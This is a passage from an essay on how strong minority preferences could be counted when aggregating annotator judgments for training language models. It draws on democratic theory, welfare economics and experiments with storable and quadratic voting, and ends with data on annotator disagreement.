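Dahl nevertheless concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". Part of the reason is that nobody can observe how strongly someone else feels, so a rule can respond only to behaviour. He also examined American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities. Equal representation in the Senate helps groups in small states, however strongly they feel. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) describes his argument that judicial review has protected the powerful rather than vulnerable minorities.

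A supermajority rule has the same weakness. Suppose B is a model's usual answer, and the developer will replace it only if two-thirds of people prefer A. Only 60% prefer A in the running example and its twin, so the developer keeps B in both. Total welfare is then 30 points higher than it would be with A in the running example, but 50 points lower in the twin.

Dahl's conclusion is broader than this evidence, because none of these institutions asks people how much they care. Intensity can also affect the outcome without anyone asking about it. Usher (1987), in *Intensity of Preference Under Representative Government*, points out that intensity matters when parties combine issues into platforms, since a voter may then choose a party for the one policy they care about most, but would not matter if voters settled every issue in a separate plebiscite. Training on comparisons is closer to holding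 separate plebiscites.

### Counting and weighing

*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of the four have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and would only grudgingly do anything but chat. Some theorists think he should obviously have his way, because that is fairer to him and less likely to cause a quarrel.

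Kendall and Carey agree that intensity matters, but they reject the view that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense". They care whether people will keep cooperating after a decision. As *Willmoore Kendall and the Deliberate Sense of the Community* explains, they think a majority should decide in a way that almost everyone will at least accept, which requires its members to anticipate how others will react. The couples can do this because they know one another, but a large and varied country needs institutions that slow decisions down and bring representatives into contact.

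On this account, preferences should be "both counted and weighed", and the people making the decision have to weigh them by judging what the others will tolerate, and why, rather than by applying a formula. Kendall and Carey doubt that survey questions about how strongly people agree capture the kind of intensity that matters for a political system. Mr. Smith's friends, for example, know about his afternoon and might respond differently to a guest who cared enormously about every choice.

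That kind of judgment also gives an advantage to people who are good at getting noticed. Shapiro argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources can easily take over deliberative institutions and bargain for what they want. Kendall and Carey's solution is also hard to transfer to annotation, because annotators usually work alone and never learn whom they have outvoted. A model also doesn't need the cooperation of the people who lost, although a developer may need them as customers.

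### Equal consideration and the sum of utilities

A more direct case for counting intensity starts from equality. In *Practical Ethics*, the philosopher Peter Singer defends the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that equally strong interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. He imagines two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh, and only two shots of morphine. Giving each victim one shot would be equal treatment, but the second shot would relieve more pain if it also went to the person with the crushed leg, so equal consideration supports giving that person both. By the same reasoning, counting a loss of 0.9 the same as a loss of 0.1 gives less than equal consideration to the person with more to lose.

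The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive the summing of utilities from weaker assumptions. His theorem, from 1955, has three premises:

- Each person judges risky prospects by expected utility, so a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their utilities.
- Whoever judges on behalf of society follows the same rule.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

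It follows that the social value W of a prospect is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, apart from a constant.

Because of the premise about indifference, W can depend only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's utility from the toss is the average of their utilities for the two prospects, and the social value of the toss must be the average of the two social values. Only a weighted sum of utilities always meets this requirement. Multiplying utilities, for example, does not. If one prospect gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1, both products are 0, so the social value of the toss should also be 0. But the toss gives each person 0.5, and the product is 0.25.

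In the same case, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights gives both prospects and the coin toss the same value. In a well-known 1967 objection, Peter Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance, so society should not follow the expected-utility rule. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that if people value a fair chance, their utilities should already include it. But this answer makes the theorem harder to apply, because the utility of an outcome then depends on how it came about.

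The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten doesn't change the sum, so "equal weights" has no clear meaning until everyone's utilities are on the same scale. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by considering what someone would choose if they were equally likely to be any member of the population. In the running example, that person would expect a utility of 0.64 from A and 0.94 from B, so they would choose B.

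John Rawls objected that a person in this position would have reason to avoid the worst outcome instead of maximizing the average. In the running example, both approaches favour B, which gives nobody less than 0.9. But they disagree in the earlier example, where one response is worth 1 to 90% of people and nothing to the rest, and the other is worth 0.89 to everyone. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first, which averages 0.90, while Rawls's prefers the second. Someone can therefore care deeply about intensely affected minorities without wanting to maximize total welfare.

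### Putting different people on one scale

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow rejected the calculation, taking the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A person's utilities summarize that person's choices, and multiplying all of those utilities by ten changes none of the choices. Observing people's choices therefore cannot show that one person's loss of 0.9 is greater than another's gain of 0.1, and the case for B in the running example depends on that comparison.

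People nevertheless make such comparisons all the time, as when a nurse decides which patient is in more pain or a parent decides which child needs more help. Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's “Preface”*, called Dahl's perplexity about the basis for judging intensity "peculiar". Rough comparisons often suffice. The forty have a combined 36 points at stake and the sixty have 6, so B remains the better choice unless the scale exaggerates the forty's stakes, relative to the sixty's, by more than a factor of six. A developer would still need some reason to believe the error is smaller than that.

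Several proposals would supply a common scale. Each one treats some quantity as worth the same to everybody.

| What counts as equal between people | Weight for A and for B in the running example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between a person's best and worst option | 60 and 40 | Some people hardly care about any of the options |
| The smallest difference a person can notice | 60 and 360, if each 0.1 is one noticeable step | Some people notice finer differences without caring more |
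| A dollar | 60 and 360, if each of the sixty would pay $1 and each of the forty $9 | Poorer people offer less for things that matter just as much |
| The gap between full health and death | Depends on where people place A and B between those points | People differ in how bad they consider death |

With only two options, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes the sum of utilities equivalent to a majority vote. Adding a third option can reverse the result. Suppose the forty who prefer B value C at 0.5, and the sixty who prefer A value it at 0. After rescaling, the forty's utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.44 for C. The sixty's stay at 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, because they already run from 0 to 1. The totals are then 60 for A and 94 for B. Arrow objected in 1951 that a rescaled sum can change the choice between two options in this way when a third becomes available.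 Scaling between the best and worst imaginable outcomes, instead of the best and worst available ones, would prevent this, but everyone's imagined best would have to be equally good and everyone's imagined worst equally bad.

Economists have written about noticeable differences since Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Estimating intensity from inconsistent choices relies on a similar idea, because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. An editor who spots tiny differences in wording would count for more than a careless reader, even if both would be equally happy with either version. Measuring intensity by how much people would pay favors those with higher incomes. If the forty were poor and could offer only $0.90 each, the sixty would outbid them by $60 to $36.

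Harsanyi suggested comparing whole situations. An observer would imagine having each person's tastes and history, then ask whether it is worse to be one of the sixty who go without the joke or one of the forty who have to read it. Arrow later explored this approach under the name "extended sympathy". It yields a single scale only if well-informed observers would agree. Harsanyi thought they would, because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's tastes, but an observer who has never experienced a particular humiliation may still misjudge how bad it is.

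Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, studies people who have ordinal intensities as well as ordinary preferences, which means they can rank the strengths of their preferences without putting numbers on them. For example, a person might say that the difference between A and B matters more to them than the difference between B and C. A developer could collect such rankings, but the rankings alone would not show whether one person's strongest preference is stronger than another's.

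### One person, one vote

Someone can accept that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared and still want to give each person an equal vote. In *Waldron on Democracy*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron maintains that when a society disagrees about a common decision, every man and woman has the right to help resolve it "on equal terms". People who disagree about a policy often also disagree about who has the most at stake in it. An official would have to settle part of that dispute before the vote in order to give some of them extra votes.

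Equal votes are easiest to defend when everyone has the same amount to gain or lose. In *Majority Rule Revisited*, Carey (1972) imagines five shipwreck survivors on a raft with five days' food who must sail either north or south. He asks whether the vote of a vigorous 21-year-old should count for more than that of a 75-year-old in very poor health. He finds the strongest moral defence of majority rule in a version of the story where the decision affects all five equally. Real policies affect people unequally, and Carey argues that majority rule has no way to deal with this. He also imagines a device attached to television sets that would instantly register what a majority wants on every issue, and he thinks most people would regard government by it as collective suicide.

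The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. That would satisfy Carey's concern but not Waldron's, since someone still has to judge the stakes. Other schemes avoid this by giving everyone equal power over a series of decisions and letting each person choose where to use it. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) proposes giving voters a regular vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to cast on whichever proposal they choose. Everyone gets the same number of votes, so people can be treated equally without having equal influence on every question. However, such schemes create an incentive to exaggerate.

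### Strong preferences that may not deserve more weight

Robert Nozick's "utility monster", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a creature that gains far more from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up. Maximizing total welfare would require everyone else to give it everything they have. Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a life so much better than any human life, so intuitions about the case are unreliable. Measuring everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 limits how much any one person can count. But people differ in how much they can suffer or enjoy, so setting that limit is a moral decision about how much those differences should matter.

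Fanatics are a more realistic problem. Suppose in the running example that A is a respectful answer about a religion, B is the same answer without the respectful tone, and the forty prefer B because they hate the religion's followers. The votes and utilities are unchanged, so B still has the higher total, 94 to 64. A utilitarian can reply that the believers may not be among the hundred people, and that their losses also belong in the sum. But if there are few believers and many fanatics, adding the believers' losses may not change the result. R. M. Hare accepted this implication in principle, but he expected very few people to keep such preferences after fully imagining themselves in their victims' position.

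People can also make their own preferences more demanding. Ronald Dworkin imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and rare claret and then needs more money to be as satisfied as everyone else. This is mainly an objection to giving everyone equal satisfaction. A utilitarian would often give Louis less, because the same money produces more enjoyment elsewhere. But satisfying a preference about model responses does not use up a scarce resource, so if Louis trained himself to be outraged by a harmless phrase, his outrage would count against it. One reply, developed by G. A. Cohen, is to discount only the tastes for which people are responsible. A strong aversion caused by injury or upbringing would then keep its full weight, but annotation data rarely show where an aversion came from.

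Many strong preferences concern how other people should live. Suppose ten people in a hundred would ask a model frank questions about contraception and would each lose 0.9 if it refused to answer. The other ninety would never ask, but they disapprove and would each gain 0.2 if it refused. Refusal wins the vote by 90 to 10 and also wins on total preference strength, 18 to 9, so counting intensity does not help the ten. Dworkin called wishes like those of the ninety "external preferences". He argued that counting them undermines the claim to treat people as equals, because how much the ten receive then depends on what others think of their way of life.

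Harsanyi came to agree that antisocial preferences and preferences about other people's affairs should be left out of the sum. In the contraception example, only the ten's 9 points would remain. But some preferences about others are benevolent. People who want a model to withhold suicide methods may be worried about strangers, and excluding every preference about others would discard that concern too. A comparison label also doesn't show whether the annotator disliked an answer for themselves or disapproved of someone else receiving it.

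T. M. Scanlon argued in "Preference and Urgency" (1975) that the strength of people's preferences should not be the measure of what they owe one another. Someone might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to their god. Scanlon argued that this does not give them as strong a claim to help with the monument as they would have to help getting enough food. In his view, how urgent a need is depends on standards that people with different tastes can accept, and health and food rank high by those standards even for people who say they want something else more.

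Judging preferences by urgency can also help people whose preferences are weak. Someone who has lived with poor treatment for years may no longer expect or ask for anything better, so a record of intensity would understate their need. But people may disagree about what is urgent. A majority may see a religious rule about burial as comparable to the monument, while the minority sees it as a basic requirement of a decent life. A utilitarian can avoid listing urgent needs by arguing that food usually matters more because people need it for almost everything else they want. That explains most ordinary cases, but it implies that the monument matters more whenever the builder really would be better off with it.

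### Strong feelings, high stakes and rights

*Arrow and Democratic Practice* asks whether, instead of counting equally, votes should be weighted by how intensely people want a policy "or the degree to which the decision affects those individuals". Intensity and effect often go together, and "utility" can refer to either, but people may feel strongly about something that hardly affects them. A right differs from both because it can limit what a majority may do even when the majority has more to gain.

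Suppose a model often uses exclamation marks. Of 100 people, 70 like them slightly, by 0.05 each, and 30 detest them, by 0.3 each. Adding up the strength of these feelings favours removing the marks, by 9 to 3.5. But the punctuation does not affect anyone's health, income or freedom, so a rule based only on effects on people's lives would give almost no reason to keep or remove it.

Suppose an answer recommends grapefruit juice. Five people in a hundred take a statin that grapefruit makes more dangerous, but they do not know this. All one hundred prefer a short answer to one with a warning. A survey would find no intense minority, and any rule that adds up stated preferences would leave the warning out, even though the five have far more at stake than anyone else. Protecting them requires medical knowledge of how the answer could affect them.

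Suppose someone asks a model for a private person's home address. Each of 99 curious people would gain 0.02 from seeing it, and the person who lives there would lose 1. The curious people are in the majority, and their total gain of 1.98 is larger than the resident's loss. If the resident has a right to privacy, neither fact makes it permissible for the model to reveal the address, though the resident could give permission.

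| | Exclamation marks | Grapefruit warning | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Keep them | Leave it out | Reveal it |
| Add up how strongly people feel | Remove them | Leave it out | Reveal it |
| Add up effects on people's lives | Little to choose | Include it | Depends on what counts as a benefit |
| Respect individual rights | Either is allowed | No clear answer | Refuse |

Dahl's comparison between intensity and natural rights combines two different reasons for protecting a minority. If a group feels strongly, a developer needs to find out how strongly. If it has more at stake, the developer may need to find out what happens to its members after they use an answer. If the group has a right, the developer needs a fixed limit on training, however well it can measure intensity. Many utilitarians defend rights as rules that increase welfare in the long run, but they too would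 usually want the model to follow the rule without recalculating total welfare for each request.

### What annotators are supposed to contribute

These arguments treat a label as something like a vote, which may not be its purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles annotators can have: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, providing evidence, or exercising authority over the model as representatives of the public.

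Coyne classifies the work of Ouyang and colleagues as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this reading, the strength of an annotator's own feelings is irrelevant. A rating of "much better" is useful only as a prediction of how strongly the designers would prefer the response. A minority of annotators who object to a response should get no extra weight unless the designers want to consider such objections. Coyne accepts that designers may want this, in which case they should choose annotators for their ability to do it.

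When annotators judge a matter of fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, their answers should be weighted by reliability rather than strength of preference. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) questions whether intensity is relevant to matters of judgment. If annotators judge independently and have two answers to choose from, the best weight for each is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that their judgment is right. A doctor who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The doctor should outweigh seven laypeople who disagree, however strongly they feel. Confidence should add weight only to the extent that confident annotators are right more often.

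Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community values, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage on each side, not only the majority's verdict, because the division of opinion is itself the fact to estimate. This preserves more information, but it can't distinguish the running example from its twin, since both have the same percentage. A developer who wants to know how much offence a word causes needs evidence of how strongly people react as well as how many do. People outside the affected group could help to estimate this if they are good judges of how its members feel.

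Treating annotators as authorities makes them something like a small legislature. Coyne argues that a single annotator lacks this authority, but that a random or representative group might have it if the developer agrees to accept its decisions. The arguments about equal votes then apply. Majority rule is a natural starting point, especially if people who lose on one question can win on others, though fairness might also justify giving a minority group extra weight. A rule that counts intensity would have to be open to everyone on the same terms, as a bonus vote is. If developers privately decided whose feelings deserved more weight, they would take back some of the authority they had given away.

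Coyne advises developers to use different procedures for different questions. Designers could decide matters of tone, because they have an interest in how their product sounds. Questions of factual accuracy require evidence from people who know the subject, and questions of offensiveness require evidence about community standards. Coyne would give representative annotators authority over politically controversial questions. Designers could thus settle a disagreement about tone even against a minority's strong feelings, while equally strong feelings about an offensive word would be relevant evidence.

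Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to take minority preferences into account when it is ethically important to do so. One suggested cause is that developers treat annotators as extensions of themselves when they should treat them as representatives or as evidence about the public. Developers may then remove annotators with unusual views or average out their labels as noise. This would explain why some minority preferences are lost, but not the one in the running example, where a perfectly representative panel with nobody removed would still choose A by 60 to 40.

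The distinction also limits the democratic defence of that result. One person, one vote can justify overruling the forty if the hundred people exercise authority on equal terms, but not if a developer selected annotators for agreeing with the company, because the forty's views might then never have been counted.

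## Voting systems that record intensity

Cardinal voting systems let people report which option they prefer and how strongly they prefer it. People may overstate how strongly they feel, and the main systems differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### Score voting

In score voting, each voter gives every option a number on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting is the simplest version, with a scale of only 0 and 1. If everyone in the running example scores the responses honestly on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores equal their utilities. B then wins 94 to 64, and A wins 96 to 46 in the twin, so the better response wins both times.

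But the sixty have a reason to be dishonest. Someone who gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to A's lead. Lowering B's score to 0 raises that to a full point, with no downside for that person. If 34 of the sixty do this, B's total falls to 63.4 and A wins. The forty can do little in reply, because they already use nearly the whole scale. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, A wins by 60 to 40, as in a majority vote. Exaggeration helps people with weak preferences most, because they have the most unused room on the scale.

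Exaggerating scores carries no such risk with only two options, but a third can make it risky. Someone who scores B at 0 to help A also gives up the chance to help B beat C, which matters if C might win.

People may inflate their answers even when no decision depends on them. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, describe ordinary opinion surveys as a setting where "talk is cheap". Some people may say they strongly support abortion rights because they care about the issue, and others because they think a loyal Democrat should say so. Both groups choose the end of the scale, so researchers cannot distinguish them by their answers.

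### Storable votes

Limiting the number of votes each person has discourages exaggeration, because extra votes on one issue leave fewer for the others. *Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) describes a hypothetical committee that meets regularly and lets its members save a vote at one meeting to use at a later one. In later versions, each person has a regular vote on every decision and a small stock of bonus votes to use whenever they like. The side with more votes wins each decision.

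If the running example is the only decision, nobody has a reason to save a bonus vote, and A still wins. Suppose instead that each of the hundred people has one bonus vote and also faces a second question, on which each has 0.5 at stake. The sixty use their bonus votes on the second question, because they have only 0.1 at stake in the choice between A and B. The forty use theirs on B, which wins by 80 to 60. In the twin, the sixty use theirs on A, which wins by 120 to 40, so the bonus votes distinguish two populations that look identical in a majority vote.

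*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with a permanent minority. Fifty-five people want to pass three proposals, and the other 45 want to block all three. The last column shows the result if each person adds one bonus vote to the proposal they care about most.

| | Value of winning to each of the 55 | Value of winning to each of the 45 | Majority vote | With one bonus vote each |
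|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 3 | 1 | Passes 55–45 | Passes 110–45 |
| Proposal 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes 55–45 | Passes 55–45 |
| Proposal 3 | 1 | 3 | Passes 55–45 | Fails 55–90 |

The total value rises from 330 to 410. Vote trading could not achieve this, because the 55 already win everything and would gain nothing from a trade.

A well-organized majority can still prevent the defeat. If 36 of the 55 move their bonus votes to proposal 3, it passes by 91 to 90. But the minority could then concentrate on a different proposal. The majority needs 36 bonus votes to protect each proposal, or 108 for all three, and it has only 55. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, after an imaginary officer who must divide soldiers among several battlefields. The minority is in a weaker position if its opponents know its priorities in advance.

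The best strategy can be hard to calculate, so *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested whether people could use the system. The researchers put 182 students into groups of two, three or six, which voted on two or three proposals in a row. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money when a vote went their way. The researchers measured success on a scale where 0 means choosing at random whenever the group disagrees, and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes scored 38 points higher in groups of two, 4 points higher in groups of six, and 3 points lower in groups of three.

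Groups of two gained most because ordinary voting produces a tie whenever two people disagree. In groups of three, a majority vote already works well, and someone who has saved several votes can dominate the last decision without caring much about it. Few students used the theoretically best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that was enough for the groups to earn about as much as the theory predicted.

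Casella and colleagues ran experiments on permanent minorities with 167 students, mostly in committees of three against two. The two sides always disagreed, so the minority would never have won an ordinary vote. With two bonus votes per person and two proposals, minorities whose members all had the same intensity won 22 to 26% of the time. When each member's intensity was random, minorities of two won only about 15% of the time, because members often spent their bonus votes on different proposals.

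On a similar 0-to-100 scale, storable votes raised total payoffs by 2 points when group members shared an intensity and lowered them by 10 when they did not. When intensity varies at random within each group, the larger side should usually win. The case for storable votes is strongest for groups like the forty, whose members all care about the same thing.

Results from a real electorate were more favourable. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, asked students voting in university elections how much each contest mattered to them and where they would use a bonus vote, then simulated many elections from the answers. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15 to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and its victories raised total welfare 85 to 95% of the time. The bonus votes were hypothetical, so the students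 had no reason to use them strategically.

### Quadratic voting

In a large electorate, storable votes show which issue matters most to someone but not by how much, because the best use of several bonus votes is to put them all on one issue. Quadratic voting lets people spend credits on votes, and each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. The first takes 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, so n votes take n² credits in total. The side with more votes wins.

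The price is meant to make people buy votes in proportion to their intensity. Suppose someone's intensity is v, and one more vote has a chance q of changing the result. The expected benefit of that vote is q × v. When someone already has n votes, the cost of buying slightly more rises at a rate of 2n. They should keep buying until the cost matches the benefit:

2n = q × v, and so n = (q/2) × v.

If q is the same for everyone, a person who cares nine times as much buys nine times as many votes. In the running example, each of the sixty buys 0.1 units of votes and each of the forty buys 0.9, so B wins by 36 to 6. In the twin, A wins by 54 to 4. Exaggerating no longer benefits a voter, because if one of the sixty bought as many votes as one of the forty, they would pay 81 times as much for nine times the influence.

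Other pricing rules do not have this effect. If every vote cost the same, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want as many as possible, and everyone else would buy none. If n votes cost n³ credits, an extra vote would cost about 3n², and votes would be proportional to the square root of intensity. Each of the forty would then buy three times as many votes as each of the sixty, instead of nine times as many. B would still win, by 120 to 60, but a minority of only 20 with the same individual stakes would lose by 80 to 60, despite having more than twice as much at stake in total. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a quadratic price makes the cost of an extra vote rise linearly.

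Lalley and Weyl also show that q is not quite the same for everyone. When most of the total intensity is on one side, a person with an extreme preference for the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. This becomes less likely as the electorate grows, and they prove that the expected loss of welfare approaches zero. The theorem does not guarantee a small loss for a small committee. It also assumes that voters' preferences are independent, that voters act alone, and that they pay with money.

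When voters cooperate, the number of votes they buy no longer reliably reflects how much they care. One person who buys ten votes spends 100 credits, but ten people who buy one vote each spend only 10 in total. Someone who cares strongly could save credits by persuading friends to buy some of the votes, or by opening several accounts. A group can also agree to buy more votes than its members would buy separately. If each of the sixty counted A's value to all sixty, each would buy votes as though their own intensity were 6 instead of 0.1. They would then have 360 units to the forty's 36, unless the forty organized too.

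Under the theory, people in a large electorate also have very little reason to vote. When one side is clearly ahead, doubling the number of voters roughly halves how many votes a typical person buys, so with a million voters almost everyone would buy a tiny fraction of one vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) criticize the main papers on quadratic voting for mostly assuming that everybody votes and that all voters are "hyper-rational". In real elections, people turn out for other reasons, such as a sense of duty, and those reasons may also affect how many votes they buy.

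### What an equal budget measures

Because payment in money favours the rich, many versions of quadratic voting give everyone the same number of artificial credits to spend across several issues. The credits have no other use, so a voter who spends them on one issue gives up only influence over the others.

Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, work out how people should spend such a budget if they believe that an extra vote is equally likely to matter on every issue. With 100 credits, the best number of votes on issue k is

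10 × v(k) / √(v(1)² + v(2)² + … + v(K)²),

where v(1) to v(K) are the person's intensities on all K issues. Someone with intensities of 0.8 and 0.6 on two issues buys 8 votes on one and 6 on the other. Someone with intensities of 0.08 and 0.06 buys exactly the same votes. Dividing by the person's own total removes any difference in how much people care overall.

An equal budget can therefore reverse the result in the running example. Suppose the hundred people have 100 credits each to spend on the choice between A and B and on one other question:

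| What is at stake in the other question | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for each of the sixty, 0.1 for each of the forty | 66 | 398 |
| 0.1 for each of the sixty, 0.9 for each of the forty | 424 | 283 |

In the second row, the forty care nine times as much as the sixty about both questions. Everyone splits their credits equally between the two, so the larger group wins both. Equal budgets help a minority that cares unusually strongly about a particular issue, but not one that has more at stake in everything.

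Casella and Sanchez note that the problem shrinks if people's overall totals are similar, which is more likely when the ballot covers many issues. Anyone who thinks each person's concerns should have the same total weight may not see a problem. But a budget would be harder to interpret when annotators label model responses, because they usually judge different prompts. An annotator with ten trivial comparisons would spend as many credits as one with ten comparisons about medical treatment.

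### Tests of quadratic voting

Casella and Sanchez tried both kinds of budget on 647 Californians, using four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the state's 2016 ballot. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each one was. About half then received a bonus vote. The rest used a simplified quadratic system, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2.

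Bonus votes and quadratic voting both gave the same four results as a majority vote. The researchers then created 10,000 artificial electorates for each system by drawing participants at random. A minority won at least one proposal in 35% of the electorates with bonus votes and in 30% of those with quadratic voting. On a scale where 0 is a random decision and 100 is the best possible result, bonus votes scored 85 on average, compared with 71 for majority voting in the same sample. Quadratic voting scored 98, compared with 94 for majority voting in its sample. None of these differences was statistically significant.

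When the simulations used the votes participants had actually chosen, total welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28% of the electorates where a minority won under bonus votes, and in 36% of those where a minority won under quadratic voting. One reason is that participants concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24%. The welfare measure also relied on a fixed budget of points, so it could not show whether some people cared more than others about all four proposals.

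Other researchers have used quadratic voting as a survey tool. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked Americans about ten policies, including abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point rating scale, 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 to both.

| | Rating scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
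| Share who completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of changed answers | 1 | 5 |
| Share with strong answers on at least eight policies | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The figures for strong answers come from the people who used both methods. An answer counted as strong if it was at either end of the rating scale or used at least three quadratic votes. Quadratic voting also separated people whom the rating scale grouped together. Of the answers at the top of the rating scale, 42% came with a request for information about how to influence the policy. The share was almost the same for answers with three or more quadratic votes in favour, but it was lower for exactly three votes and higher for four or more.

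Asking for information takes almost no effort, so Cavaillé and colleagues used more demanding tests. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a rating scale, a rating scale with an extra question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Participants could then give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about abortion or the minimum wage.

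Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than ratings did. In the later tests, the estimated relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong for quadratic votes as for ratings, though the smaller sample made these estimates less certain. Adding the importance question to the rating scale helped less, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Quadratic votes also better indicated who would benefit from a policy. Most men and women strongly supported equal pay on the rating scale, but the more quadratic votes people cast for it, the more likely they were to be women.

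Participants had to watch a 90-second video explaining quadratic voting, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy may not care about it equally.

The quadratic price and the budget seem to work only together. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) ran two online experiments, one about which social causes the government should fund and the other about what makes a video enjoyable to watch. Neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor a quadratic price without a budget gave results significantly different from those of a rating scale. This fits the theory, since voters have a reason to save credits only if they can run out of them.

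### The case for ordinal ballots

A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, since voting for the option they like less can only hurt them. It is also simple, because voters do not need to learn how many credits each extra vote takes, guess which issues will be close, or decide how many credits to save.

Ordinal ballots lose part of this advantage when there are more options. In the running example with C added, B has the highest Borda score, 0.7 to A's 0.6. If 21 of the sixty falsely rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.595 and A wins. Under score voting, 34 people had to exaggerate before A won, so the Borda count is easier to manipulate in this case. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner from three or more options without using chance or letting one person dictate the result, it sometimes rewards a dishonest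 ballot.

Ordinal ballots also avoid the need for a common scale. In score voting on a 0-to-10 scale, a cautious person who scores two options 4 and 6 has a fifth as much influence over the gap between them as someone who scores them 0 and 10, even if both people care equally. If they ranked the options instead, they would have the same influence.

The possible gain from recording intensity is often small. Majority voting scored 94 out of 100 in Casella and Sanchez's quadratic sample, and Condorcet winners had the highest total rating in about 95% of the simulated elections with German politicians. The errors and dropouts that come with a complicated ballot could outweigh such a small gain. The gain is larger when one side cares far more than the other, as in the running example, but someone choosing a voting system may not know in advance which issues are like that.

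## What annotator disagreement data show

To show that majority aggregation harms an intense minority in practice, researchers would need evidence that a group like the forty in the running example consistently prefers B, has more at stake than the sixty, and still gets A from the trained model. Published annotation data provide evidence on each of these points, but rarely on all three at once.

A 60–40 split can also arise without any such minority. Some annotators may guess. An ambiguous prompt may lead annotators to judge the same answer as a reply to different questions. They may also agree about how bad a response is but give it different scores.

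### How often people disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and rated the better response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a gap of two or more points as a significant preference. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

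The researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
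| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements look like differences in taste rather than mistakes, but many concern minor matters. Someone who dislikes bullet points can usually still use the answer. Where the request was ambiguous, a model could satisfy everyone by asking what the user meant or answering both interpretations. Refusals are more likely to involve high stakes, but they appear often in only one of the datasets.

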